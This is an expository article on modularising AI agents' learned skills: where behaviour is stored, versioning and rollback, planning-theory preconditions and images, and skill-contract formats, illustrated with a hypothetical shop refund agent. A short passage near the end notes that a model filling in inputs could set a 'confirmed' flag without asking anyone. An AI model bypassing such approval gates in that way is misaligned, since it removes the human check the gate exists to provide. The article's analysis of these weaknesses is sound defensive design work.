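# Whether the learned capabilities of AI agents can be split into modules that can be inspected and rolled back

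## Skills, modules and the places where an agent's behaviour is stored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, works through a task step by step. On its own, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, gives the model a goal and a list of tools (such as an order database, a payment system and an email account), carries out the action the model picks, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as observation, reasoning, action and next observation. The model stores nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, attributes capability to the model, and reliability and memory to the loop.

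Agents keep gaining capabilities after release as people write instructions for them, as they save notes on past jobs, or as developers train the model further. Any of these changes can break something that worked before. Software engineers have long dealt with this problem by keeping old versions and by building programs out of modules, parts they can change, replace or remove without altering what the other parts do. Some researchers and companies want to treat an agent's learned capabilities the same way. Each capability would be a separate skill, a named, reusable unit of behaviour that the agent can call on for a kind of task. People could read a change before it goes live and reverse it if it goes wrong.

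A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent with three skills, which look up orders, issue refunds and notify customers. The working refund skill checks that a returned item has reached the warehouse, then pays back its price. On a Monday evening the shop updates this skill to handle orders of several items, but the new version has a fault. When a customer returns one item out of four, the agent refunds all four. The notification skill, which hasn't been changed, then emails the customer the wrong amount. The shop notices on Wednesday. What it can do about the fault depends heavily on where the refund skill is stored.

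### Four places to keep a learned behaviour

For a fixed architecture, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) writes a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its possible outputs given the context $c$ and the weights $\theta$. The weights are the numbers in the neural network that training adjusts. The context is all the text the model takes as input when it produces its next output. Experience can change later behaviour only by changing the weights or the context, though in practice engineers can store that experience in more than two places.

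The shop could train the refund procedure into the model's own weights, or it could keep those weights fixed and train a small add-on. One kind of add-on is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Another is a soft prompt, a short block of trained numbers that is placed before the text the model reads and need not correspond to any words. The shop could also write a skill file, which holds the procedure as text instructions, often with code, for the model to read when it needs them. Finally, the procedure might exist only in the agent's memory, which consists of notes and records of earlier jobs that the harness saves and copies back into the context.

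| Place | Who can read it | What a version is | What deleting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody in any useful sense; whoever holds the model sees numbers | A complete copy of the model | Nobody can reliably cut out one procedure; going back to an older copy discards everything trained since |
| Adapter or soft prompt | Again only numbers, though in a separate file with a known purpose | One small file, which works only with the model underneath it | Removes the addition and leaves the fixed model as it was |
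| Skill file | Anyone who can follow the instructions and the code | A copy of the folder | Later sessions cannot load it; a session already running may still hold its text |
| Memory and context | Anyone with access to the store or the logs | A snapshot at one moment | Removes the entry, but not other notes that the agent derived from it |

The literature largely agrees on the drawbacks of storing an agent's behaviour in model weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls knowledge in the parameters hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, and asks "where exactly in the weights is the user's birthday stored?" *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a single set of weights has to serve millions of users with different histories and preferences, which is a problem for a shop that needs an agent to follow its own returns policy. *Memory for Autonomous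 LLM Agents* groups adapters with retrained weights. Adapters do seem similarly hard to inspect, but they seem easier to delete because an adapter stored in its own file can be removed.

The readable places have a different weakness. *Memento-Skills* (2026) points out that when the weights are frozen, all adaptation must come from the input. An agent that rewrites its own skill library therefore changes its behaviour without changing the model, so an old copy of the model does not record how the agent used to act. Context can also be lost when a conversation grows too long and the harness compacts it, replacing the older part with a summary. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. For example, an instruction never to refund more than the returned item's price could disappear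 without anybody deleting it. Some proposals add version control to memory, including *ChronoMem* (2026), which pairs it with rollback.

### From sub-policies to skill files

Reusable skills are older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, were already dividing long tasks into sub-policies. These were learned routines, such as getting to a door, that a higher-level controller could reuse whenever it needed them. They were typically tables or networks of numbers, which made them hard to read.

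*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored an agent's skills as code, without retraining the underlying model, GPT-4. GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. The system ran each program, fed errors and game messages back to GPT-4 for another attempt, and used a separate GPT-4 critic to check whether the task was done. It saved the programs that passed in a library, indexed by a description of what they did, and fetched the five most relevant for each new task.

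The team then tested the library on four tasks the agent had not seen, in a fresh world, with three tries at each. Voyager succeeded in all twelve tries with the library and in eleven without it. The library's main benefit was speed, since tasks took an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting with it and 26 to 36 without it. The more interesting result for modularity is that the skills were also of some use to a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve tries alone but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. But the library was meant to grow. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists its membership as the only thing about it that changes over time, and a library that only gains skills has no earlier versions of a skill to go back to.

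The format that caught on came from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) described a skill as a folder containing any scripts or reference documents and a file named SKILL.md, which holds the skill's name, description and instructions. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the rest if the task seems to call for it. Anthropic launched the feature for its own products in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December.

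Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these tools closely, read the new specification the next day and, in *Agent Skills* (2025), called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". For example, the Agent Skills overview page refers to "portable, version-controlled folders", but Agent Skills' *Specification* mentions a version number only as an example of optional metadata, so version control has to come from elsewhere, such as the tools programmers already use for code. In October 2026, when Anthropic proposed numbered releases, KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the specification itself had no version number either.

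None of this slowed adoption. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reported adoption by more than 70 agent platforms as of 22 October 2026, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, with 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installed. On the same day, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, announced that it had taken over the standard. Totals for published skills are rough because marketplaces overlap. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched collections listing a total of 3.38 million skills in April 2026. They picked out 155 relevant skills, but only 83 remained after they removed duplicates.

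### Why modules appeal

Keeping each skill in its own folder makes it easier to trace a problem to a particular change. If the shop receives complaints about refunds, comparing Monday's copy of the refund skill with Tuesday's shows which lines changed, and makes the lookup and notification skills less likely causes. If the shop had retrained the model instead, the comparison would show a great many slightly different numbers. Separate folders also make changes easier to review, since a colleague could have read the altered lines on Monday afternoon, before the complaints arrived.

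*Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) takes review further than most. It describes a commercial service from the company Zep AI that writes skills from recorded agent runs and keeps two views of each skill. The agent gets a plain procedure, and the human reviewer gets the same procedure with links from its claims to the events in the recorded runs that support them. Review is also needed because some skills are malicious. The paper cites a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. Although that share is small, even one could do harm if the agent using it has access to a payment system.

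Skills stored in folders can also be rolled back without training, by restoring an old folder. The same paper describes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, as difficult to inspect or undo and tied to one model. On the evidence so far, separate files do not appear to teach the agent much less than fine-tuning does. Skills compiled from a strong model's runs raised the pass rates of three weaker models on the same tasks by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, skills compiled from a small model's runs brought a gain similar to or larger than the one earlier work had reported for continuous fine-tuning. However, most of the three weaker models' gain came on tasks that the strong model had solved, and the main benchmarks did not test transfer to new tasks.

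All of this assumes that a separate file is a module, which may not be true. Badhe and colleagues call a skill modular if people can write, version, check and update it without altering the model's weights or the harness. These criteria cover how people edit skills, but changing a module in the full sense also leaves the other skills behaving as before. The shop's three skills all run through one model and often share one context, so whether changing one affects the others has to be measured.

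### Reading a change and predicting its behaviour

Anthropic advises anyone installing a skill from a less trusted source to audit it first, starting with its files. This is sensible, and a careful reader might well have caught the line that refunds the whole order. But reading the instructions doesn't establish what the agent will do with them, so Badhe and colleagues rate skills as only partly verifiable before use, below ordinary software tools and fixed workflows.

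Gao and colleagues found that identical skill files produced different behaviour in different setups, and that sometimes the agent never opened the files. They tested their 83 skills for auditing smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) in seven combinations of harness and model. The best combination, OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5, improved its score for detecting flaws by 22.8%. It was also the only one to activate the skills consistently in every audit. Tests of different harnesses with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggested that the model was the main influence on whether skills helped. A short refund procedure should be more predictable than an open-ended audit, but even a clear procedure has no effect if the agent does not load it.

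Storing a skill as code makes the agent's behaviour somewhat easier to predict. If a script calculates the refund, a reviewer can run it on a four-item order and see the amount, which will be the same every time. The model still determines whether the agent runs the script. Nobody can read an adapter, but a developer can predict a good deal of what it does by running the model with it on a thousand old orders.

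### Three meanings of rollback

On Wednesday the shop rolls back the refund skill. In the narrow sense, rollback means putting the stored version, Monday's folder, back into use. For skill files this is close to a solved problem. In the service that Chalef and colleagues describe, nobody can alter a version once it exists. Restoring an old version creates a new one with the old content, so the history still shows that the faulty version was live in between.

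Restoring the agent's earlier behaviour is harder than restoring the skill's folder. While the faulty version was live, the agent may have saved a note that orders of several items get a full refund, and that note will still be added to the context after the folder is restored. The company that supplies the model may have replaced it in the meantime, or someone may have adjusted the notification skill to suit the new refund skill. Model weights can't be read in the way a skill file can, but restoring an old copy brings back the old model exactly, though it also loses everything else the later training taught. For skills built from recorded runs, Chalef and colleagues set a stricter requirement than restoring a file: deleting a source must also remove its effect.

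No change to a folder can recover the money the shop has overpaid or the emails it has sent with wrong amounts. The shop can ask for the money back and send corrections, but some customers will not reply. Engineers call such offsetting actions compensation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, argues that skills need stricter standards for authorisation and reversal than facts do, because the model may weigh a recalled fact as evidence but can act on a recalled skill through its tools. The survey finds that skill libraries mostly fall short of those standards, because their designers optimised them for easy accumulation and reuse and gave little attention to testing before reuse or rollback after harm. To begin compensating, the shop needs a list of the refunds that the faulty version issued, which it has only if the agent recorded the version of the skill in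 use at each payment.

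## When preconditions and postconditions are enough to describe a learned skill

If the shop wants to replace its refund skill and leave the lookup and notification skills alone, it needs to know exactly what those two depend on. Programmers usually describe a part of a program by its precondition, what must be true before it runs, and its postcondition, what should be true afterwards. They can often work out both by reading ordinary code, but somebody has to run a learned skill to find out when it works and what is true afterwards. Researchers in reinforcement learning and robot planning have worked out fairly exactly when such a description is sufficient. Their examples mostly involve robots, but the definitions apply equally well to refunds.

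### Options and images

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard formal model of a skill, called an option. An option has a policy, which picks each action; an initiation set, which contains the states in which the option can start; and a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. A robot's state includes things like joint angles and the positions of objects. The state for the shop's agent would have to include the order database, the payments, the emails sent, and the text in the model's context, because the model's next action depends on that text.

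The initiation set is a precondition. The termination condition looks like a postcondition, but it covers every state in which the option would stop, including states that it can never reach. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, used a more exact quantity, the image. The image of an option $o$ from a set of starting states $X$ contains every state in which the agent might be after running $o$ from somewhere in $X$:

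$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\{s' : \exists s\in X,\ P(s'\mid s,o)>0\}$$

This gives a way to check a plan. Suppose the agent starts in some state in the set $Z_0$ and runs options $o_1$ to $o_n$ in order. Let $Z_i=\mathrm{Im}(Z_{i-1},o_i)$ be the set of states it might be in after step $i$. The agent can certainly run the whole plan if and only if $Z_{i-1}$ lies inside the initiation set of $o_i$ at every step. To check that the plan also reaches the goal, we can treat the goal as a final option that can start only in goal states.

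From this, Konidaris and colleagues concluded that symbols for initiation sets and images are sufficient and necessary for planning with a given set of options. A symbol here is a name for a set of states, together with a test for membership. These symbols are sufficient because the check uses nothing else. They are necessary because, for any other test, one can construct an environment in which it gives wrong answers. Such a test might still happen to work in a particular environment, for example if every option sets flags that show which options can run next.

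The result covers only whether a sequence of skills can run, not the time or other resources it uses. More importantly, a skill's image depends on where the skill started, whereas the postcondition in a contract is normally one fixed statement. This difference causes most of the problems with contracts for learned skills.

### The refund sequence as sets

Suppose the lookup skill can start whenever a customer gives a valid order number, and ends with the order's record in the context. The refund skill can start only if the record is in the context, the returned item has reached the warehouse and nobody has refunded it yet. If the plan can start from any valid order number, the lookup skill's image includes orders whose returns haven't arrived, so it doesn't fit inside the refund skill's initiation set and the plan fails the check. If the plan can start only from unrefunded orders whose returns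 have arrived, it passes, because looking up an order doesn't change whether the item has arrived or been refunded. A fixed postcondition such as "the record is loaded" would not distinguish the two cases.

The notification skill runs next, and in this example it should start only if the recorded refund equals the price of the returned items. A customer returns one item from an order of four, each costing £20. The working refund skill ends in a state with a £20 refund, which is in the notification skill's initiation set. The faulty version ends in a state with an £80 refund, which is outside that set, so the check catches the fault.

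The shop could still miss this if it considers only single-item orders, because both versions then have the same image. It could also miss it if the notification skill's stated precondition requires only that some refund exists, because the £80 refund then passes and the customer gets the wrong email.

The same reasoning gives a rule for replacing a skill safely. Suppose the new version can start everywhere the old one could and, from any given start, ends only in states where the old one could have ended. Then every plan that passed the check before will still pass, and nobody needs to re-examine the other skills. This is about as close as a description based on sets can come to making a skill a module. But useful updates often break the rule by design, since a bug fix is meant to reach states that the old version never reached. The shop then has to recheck the plans that use the skill.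 Rolling back is also a replacement, so the same applies to it.

### Two cases in which images are easy

Computing an image is intractable in general. In the worst case, an option sends every starting state to its own arbitrary end state, so the only way to describe its image is to list the results one by one. A skill that writes free-text replies to customers may be close to this case.

The simplest exception is a subgoal option, whose image is the same set of end states wherever it starts, so a single fixed postcondition is enough. A planner can build a graph of which skills can follow which by comparing each skill's end states with every skill's initiation set. This takes about $n^2$ comparisons for $n$ skills. The planner can then plan by finding a path through the graph.

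Few skills fit this description exactly. An option to walk through whichever door the robot is facing can end in different rooms, though if there are only a few doors, engineers can split it into one option per door. A looser version of the condition allows the end state to vary as long as the variation never affects which options can run next. For example, in the simulated playroom in *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018), the agent's hand stops slightly to one side of a button or the other, depending on where it came from, but it can press the button either way.

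The other exception is more useful for a shop. An abstract subgoal option sets some variables to particular values and leaves all the others alone. The variables it changes are its mask, and its image is

$$\mathrm{Im}(X,o)=\mathrm{Project}(X,\mathrm{mask}(o))\cap \mathrm{Effect}(o)$$

The projection discards the planner's information about the variables in the mask and keeps everything else. The intersection then adds the new values of those variables. For the refund skill, the mask might contain the amount repaid and the payment status, while the customer's address, the stock levels and all other orders carry over unchanged. A contract therefore only has to specify what changes.

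This can make planning very fast. Konidaris and colleagues used definitions they built by hand to reduce the playroom, which had 33 variables and 20 options, to 20 symbols. A standard planner then found a 13-step plan in under 3 milliseconds.

### Side effects and the frame problem

The frame problem in AI is that an action leaves almost everything in the world unchanged, and listing all of it is impractical. The planning language STRIPS, which dates from 1971, gets around this by assuming that any fact an action's description doesn't mention stays as it was. Konidaris and colleagues pointed out that planners of this type implicitly treat every action as an abstract subgoal option, which means they assume it has no side effects outside its mask (the set of variables it is described as changing). A programmer who writes an action by hand may have good reason to believe this. With a learned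 skill, somebody has to infer the mask from past runs and will miss any side effect that didn't occur in them.

Side effects can also depend on the state. In the playroom, moving the agent's eye in the dark changes only the eye's position. With the light on, it also changes the observed brightness, which falls with distance from the centre of the room. A tester who tried the skill only in the dark would get the mask wrong. *From Skills to Symbols* split the option into two cases with different preconditions. The shop might face a similar problem if a refund that takes an order below the free-delivery threshold also triggers a delivery charge.

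Sometimes the next skill's stated precondition is incomplete instead. *BOSS* (2025), a benchmark for robots that perform several skills in a row, includes a skill that moves a bowl to a cabinet. A potato in the bowl doesn't make this impossible and isn't covered by the skill's preconditions or effects, but it changes the robot's camera image, which can be enough to disrupt the learned policy. The skill's real initiation set is therefore smaller than the set of states that satisfy its stated precondition.

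Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured how much damage this can do. They trained robot skills separately, then ran them in sequences of three. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when each began from its usual starting states. In the ten worst sequences, the robot completed the first skill in 88.5% of runs, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. Across the whole benchmark, success fell by an average of 45% in relative terms after one handover and 51% after two.

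The team then used the simulator to put parts of the scene back where the next skill expected them.

| What the simulator reset between skills | Runs that completed all three skills |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Robot arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and objects the next skill does not handle | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

The object that the next skill had to handle was typically within a centimetre of its expected position, so a contract that covered only that object would usually have passed while the skill failed. The 51.8% is also close to 49%, the cube of 79%, which suggests that leftover changes to the scene explain most of the loss in these sequences. Resetting everything would not always work, because the next skill may need one of those changes. If it puts a bowl in the drawer, for example, the open drawer is a precondition and should stay open.

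### Adding a skill changes how the others are described

The symbols a planner needs depend on which skills it has. Konidaris and colleagues construct these symbols by grouping variables that are changed by exactly the same skills. Suppose the refund skill sets both the amount repaid and the order's status, and no other skill changes either. The planner can then treat the two variables as one unit, and the single symbol "refunded" may be enough. If the shop adds a skill for goodwill payments, which changes the amount repaid but not the status, the unit splits in two. The refund skill then needs a more detailed postcondition, even though nobody has edited it. More generally, Konidaris (2015) writes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that new high-level skills "must result in a new representation".

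A new skill's precondition can have the same effect. In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) built a system that invents symbols as it learns about a robot's skills, and found that preconditions prompted most of the new symbols. One skill's effect usually needs a symbol only if another skill depends on it. If the shop adds a loyalty skill that cancels points after a full refund but not a partial one, "refund issued" is no longer an adequate postcondition. A new skill can also make the looser subgoal condition inadequate. For example, a skill that works only from the left of the button would make the hand's exact position matter.

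Old contracts can therefore become too vague while remaining true. Version control won't reveal this, because no existing file has changed. Rolling back the refund skill and its contract can also cause problems, because the old contract may lack a distinction that a newer skill needs. The shop can partly address this by writing contracts in terms of facts that don't depend on the skill library, such as database fields, and by rechecking which skills can follow which whenever the library changes. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, defining each skill over its own set of states. If that set doesn't depend on the task, the agent can reuse the skill across tasks, though this helps less when new skills are added than when new tasks are.

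A skill's description can also omit errors when the skill comes last in a sequence. If no later skill depends on the amount refunded, a planner doesn't need a symbol that distinguishes £20 from £80, so the description leaves out the overpayment. Yang and colleagues needed an extra rule for such cases because their system could not otherwise have represented a task like spreading peanut butter, on which no other skill depended. For the shop, the simplest solution is probably to include the correct amount in the goal.

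### From certainty to probability

Sets treat a one-in-a-million outcome the same way as a common one. Small errors in a set can also change whether the planner accepts a plan. In the playroom, the positions where the hand could stop were exactly those from which it could press a button. If the learned estimate of the stopping positions were slightly too wide, the planner would reject a plan that works.

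For this reason, *From Skills to Symbols* also has a version with probabilities. The image becomes a distribution over states, and the precondition becomes the probability that the option can run in a given state. The probability that a whole plan can run is the product of the probabilities that each step can run, given that the earlier steps worked. In the computer game used to test this, one jump to the left landed on a ledge 53% of the time and on the floor 47%. The agent had nine options, but describing them took 39 separate cases. Contracts for learned skills may well grow in a similar way.

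Suppose now that each of the shop's three skills succeeds with probability 0.95. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, proved when such numbers can be combined. Each skill must reach its exit conditions with at least the stated probability from every state in its initiation set, and those exit conditions must lie inside the next skill's initiation set. The sequence then succeeds with probability at least

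$$0.95\times0.95\times0.95\approx0.857$$

This does not require the skills' failures to be independent. The second skill has a 0.95 chance of succeeding from any permitted state the first one delivers, regardless of how the first one got there. To guarantee 0.95 for the whole sequence, the shop would need about 0.983 from each skill.

The bound fails if 0.95 is only an average over test states. Suppose the shop tests its refund skill on 100 old orders, 95 with one item and five with several. The skill gets every single-item order right and every other order wrong, so it scores 0.95. Then somebody changes the lookup skill to combine a customer's recent orders into one record. If every record that reaches the refund skill now has several items, the sequence fails every time, even though the refund skill hasn't changed and its test score is still 0.95.

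Unfortunately, averages are much easier to obtain than worst-case probabilities. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the worst-case probability exactly, so they estimate it by running the skill from different starting states. The shop could similarly test each type of order separately and use the lowest score, although it might still overlook a type.

Another option is to measure the skills in the real sequence. If each of three skills fails in at most 5% of all runs, at most 15% of runs contain a failure, so at least 85% succeed, however the failures are related. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies bounds of this kind for sequences of agents. The guaranteed minimum success rate is zero when the average reliability of $m$ components is below $1-1/m$, which is two thirds for three skills. Additional measurements of how often components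 succeed together can raise this minimum. With data from a four-stage sequence, they raised it from about 0.25 to 0.41.

However, these measurements apply only to a particular combination of versions. If the shop updates the lookup skill, it has to measure the whole sequence again. A guarantee that holds from every permitted starting state still holds after the preceding skill changes, provided the new version still produces permitted states. Such a guarantee is much more useful for modularity, but also much harder to get. For a language-model agent, the starting state includes everything that earlier skills left in the context, so two runs with identical orders in the database can still start from different states.

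### Learning the conditions from experience

Writing all these conditions by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to learn them. Silver, Athalye and colleagues did this for simulated robots in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022). They cut demonstrations into segments and grouped the segments with the same effects. Whatever was true at the start of every segment in a group became the precondition. Each skill also had a neural network that proposed a specific target state and another that tried to reach it.

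The team supplied the symbols but did not assume they were complete. "Holding the stick", for example, leaves out where the robot is holding it, which matters if the robot has to reach a distant button. Their planner therefore simulated each plan before using it, and tried other target states or other plans if the simulation failed. After 1,000 demonstrations, the planner solved 84% to 99% of new tasks, depending on the environment, while a single network trained to imitate the same demonstrations solved 0.2% to 24%. The planner did worse in all four environments when it could try only one target per step. Preconditions and effects helped, but they weren't enough without the simulation, and the shop has no exact simulator of its customers.

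The method also discarded facts involving any object the skill did not affect, so a learned precondition could never have included the potato in the bowl.

More recent work has reduced the dependence on symbols written by people. If two runs of a skill look the same under the existing symbols, but one succeeds and the other fails, Yang and colleagues' system prompts GPT-5 for a new symbol to tell them apart. Once the system has resolved every such pair, its description provably agrees with all the observed runs. The proof that it also becomes accurate on new runs assumes that GPT-5 is always right about whether a symbol applies. The symbols have names in ordinary language, which makes them easier to inspect. In a simulated kitchen, the system solved 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for definitions written by an expert. Both the system and the expert's definitions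 identified all the impossible problems.

Another approach drops fixed postconditions. The system in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) learns to predict an option's result from the full current state, which amounts to an approximate image. This should cope better with side effects that depend on the situation, but a learned predictor is harder to review than a written condition. Recent work on language-model agents has mostly kept the conditions explicit. In the refund example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the surrounding system must supply valid authorisation, and the agent must then keep its refunds within the authorised limit.

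## Skill files written as contracts

Nobody can compute the exact initiation set of a skill that a language model carries out, so anyone who wants an agent to respect preconditions and postconditions has to write them down, usually in the skill file. How well this works depends on when the model reads the conditions and whether anything other than the model checks them.

### From discovery to execution

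An agent reads a skill file in stages, beginning with the name and description. The format allows 64 characters for the name and 1,024 for the description, and *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) puts their combined length at about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). If the model picks the skill, the harness loads the main instructions, which should take up fewer than 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference documents stay on disk until the agent needs them.

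The model itself chooses which skill to use. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the text that one harness gives the model, including an instruction to call a tool named Skill first if one of the listed skills covers the task. The model therefore chooses a skill before reading its full instructions. If the refund skill's instructions include "refund only items that have reached the warehouse", that line can't affect whether the model picks the skill and can only make the model stop later. A precondition that should affect the choice has to fit into the skill's description.

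It is also unclear when a skill ends. An option has a termination condition, but *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes the last stage of a skill's use only as helping to resolve the task. In practice, the model usually determines when the skill is finished, and nothing tests the postcondition unless the instructions or the harness require it.

### Three contract formats

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) represents a skill as five parts, $(P, O, A, V, F)$. $P$ is the precondition, $O$ is the operation, and $A$ is the artifact, an output of a stated type. $V$ is a validator that checks the artifact, and $F$ is the set of known ways the skill fails. A skill with no validator has a "validation gap". The system links skills into a graph, in which one skill can follow another if the earlier skill's artifact supplies part of the later skill's precondition and the types match. A maintenance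 program merges duplicate skills, repairs or retires skills that keep failing, and adds missing validators.

This resembles the check on images and initiation sets, but types are much coarser than sets of states. A £20 refund and an £80 refund are both amounts of money, so a check on types alone would still treat the faulty refund skill as compatible with the notification skill.

On ALFWorld, an agent using SkillOps solved 79.5% of tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best rival method. When Song and colleagues used the maintenance program to clean up libraries for other agents that search for skills by keyword or similarity, those agents gained 0.68 to 2.90 points. The program follows simple rules and makes almost no language model calls, so even a small gain could be worth having. But the grader counted a task as solved if the agent's list of high-level steps exactly matched the reference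 list, so these results show how well agents choose and order skills, not whether validators catch bad outcomes. The main comparison also didn't test deliberately damaged skills, because it used a library of 200 real skills and the team added damaged ones only to libraries of more than 229.

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (Peilivanidis, 2026) describes Skillware, a skill format from the company ARPA Hellenic Logical Systems that puts the work in code instead. Each bundle has five main files. One defines the inputs and their types, one holds the Python code that does the job, and one has instructions for the model on when and how to use the skill. The other two hold display information and tests that run without a model. The model chooses the skill and fills in the inputs, but it is not allowed to write its own code for the job.

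In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use skills as operating contracts for the coding agents that help build MewDesign, a commercial design product. Their contracts put more weight on authority, meaning what the agent may touch. Some terms come from past mistakes. For example, a deployment system once accepted a request before the new version was running, so the agent must now check what is running before it reports success.

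| | SkillOps | Skillware | Loop Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill runs | Precondition | Typed inputs, and a confirmation for irreversible actions | When the skill applies and what the agent must read first |
| The work | Operation | Fixed Python code | Permitted tools, permitted changes and prohibited ones |
| Afterwards | Typed artifact and a validator | Structured result | Evidence that proves success |
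| If something is wrong | Known failure modes | The code returns an error or refuses to run | Conditions under which the agent must stop |

The service that Chalef and colleagues describe also stores a contract with typed fields, including one for when not to use the skill. It generates the SKILL.md file from the contract because, as they point out, a Markdown file alone has no version history or access control.

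### The refund skill as a contract

The SkillOps format is the closest of the three to preconditions and postconditions as the previous section used those terms. The working refund skill might look like this in that format.

| Part | Refund skill |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The order's record is in the context. Every item to refund has reached the warehouse, and nobody has refunded it yet. |
| Operation | Add up the prices of the returned items and pay that amount to the customer. |
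| Artifact | A refund record with the order number, the items, the amount and the payment reference. |
| Validator | The amount in the payment system equals the total price of the items that the warehouse has recorded as returned. |
| Failure modes | The payment system times out after paying, and a second attempt pays twice. A discount on the whole order makes the listed item prices too high. |

The validator compares two records that the skill did not produce. If it used the skill's own total, the faulty version would pass, because that version would have calculated £80 and paid £80. Pang and colleagues have a similar rule that evidence should, where practical, come from a different system than the one that carried out the action.

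Even so, this validator would catch the £80 refund only after the shop had paid it. For an action that is hard to reverse, the shop should probably split the skill in two. The first skill would propose a refund for the validator to check, and the second would pay it. Skillware has a `dry_run` option for this, which previews an action without carrying it out.

Unlike Pang and colleagues' contracts, the SkillOps contract also has no part that states what the skill must leave alone. Such a part helps with the frame problem, because the shop no longer has to rely on past runs to reveal every side effect. If the skill's database login can write only to the payment fields, the database itself limits what the skill can change there. But the login can't prevent side effects in other systems, such as a delivery charge that a refund triggers automatically.

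### What published skills contain

Published skills are much less complete than this. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh and 23,199 from software projects on GitHub. They then read 180 skills closely, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering.

| What the skill file covers | Share of the 180 skills |
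|---|---|
| When to use the skill | 100% |
| Interacting with the user, such as asking for consent | 63% |
| Handling failures | 50% |
| Prohibitions and other constraints | 45% |
| Checking the output | 33% |
| Preparing the environment | 25% |
| Which inputs the skill needs and where to find them | 22% |

Although 100% of the sampled skills state when to use them, that statement is often a trigger rather than a precondition. For example, a skill may say "use this when a customer asks for their money back", but a customer can ask long before the parcel arrives. The rows on inputs and the environment are closer to preconditions, but they cover only about a quarter of the sample. Output checks are the closest to postconditions, and two thirds of the skills lack them. Since the sample gives rare areas as much weight as common ones, the shares for all published skills could be quite different.

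The optional fields at the top of the file show the same pattern across the larger collection. Only 4% of registry skills and 3% of project skills had a value in the compatibility field, while 15% and 12% listed the tools the skill may use.

Gao and colleagues also looked at 444 skills that people had edited. The edits mostly changed the workflow or the domain knowledge, and hardly touched the parts about monitoring progress and recovering from failures. Gao and colleagues describe those parts as stable, but since many skills have nothing on these points, it seems at least as likely that people neglect them.

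*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) compared 238 skill files from popular repositories with published advice on how to write them. It defined 26 ways of departing from that advice and found at least one in over 99% of the files. Some of these departures are mild, such as a file of more than 5,000 words, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that nearly all the files are seriously flawed. Skill authors rarely corrected these problems later, but they do revise their skills in substantive ways. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 skills and found that most revisions changed a rule or a procedure.

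### Which conditions code can enforce

Peilivanidis describes Skillware as auditable and deterministic. This is largely true of the code, which a reviewer can read and which gives the same result for the same inputs and data. In tests on 23 models, Skillware also eliminated errors in the inputs that models passed to tools.

But the model still chooses the inputs. A type check rejects a word where the code expects a number, but it accepts a well-formed request to refund all four items, even if the customer returned only some of them, and the code then refunds all four. To prevent this, the code would have to look up the returned items itself instead of taking a list from the model.

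Skillware's confirmation gate has a similar weakness. For irreversible actions, the code won't run unless the inputs include `confirmed: true`. This stops a model that leaves out the confirmation, but a model that fills in the inputs could also set this one without asking anyone. The gate would be much stronger if the harness set the value after a person pressed a button.

Pang and colleagues are unusually frank about which of their controls work without the model's cooperation. Code checks that a human approved the exact version in question and that the test results belong to that version. The prohibitions are weaker because restricted tools enforce only some of them, and the rest are just text in the skill. Two agents can still work on the same item at once, because the rule against it relies on them following a protocol. Only humans can release anything to customers.

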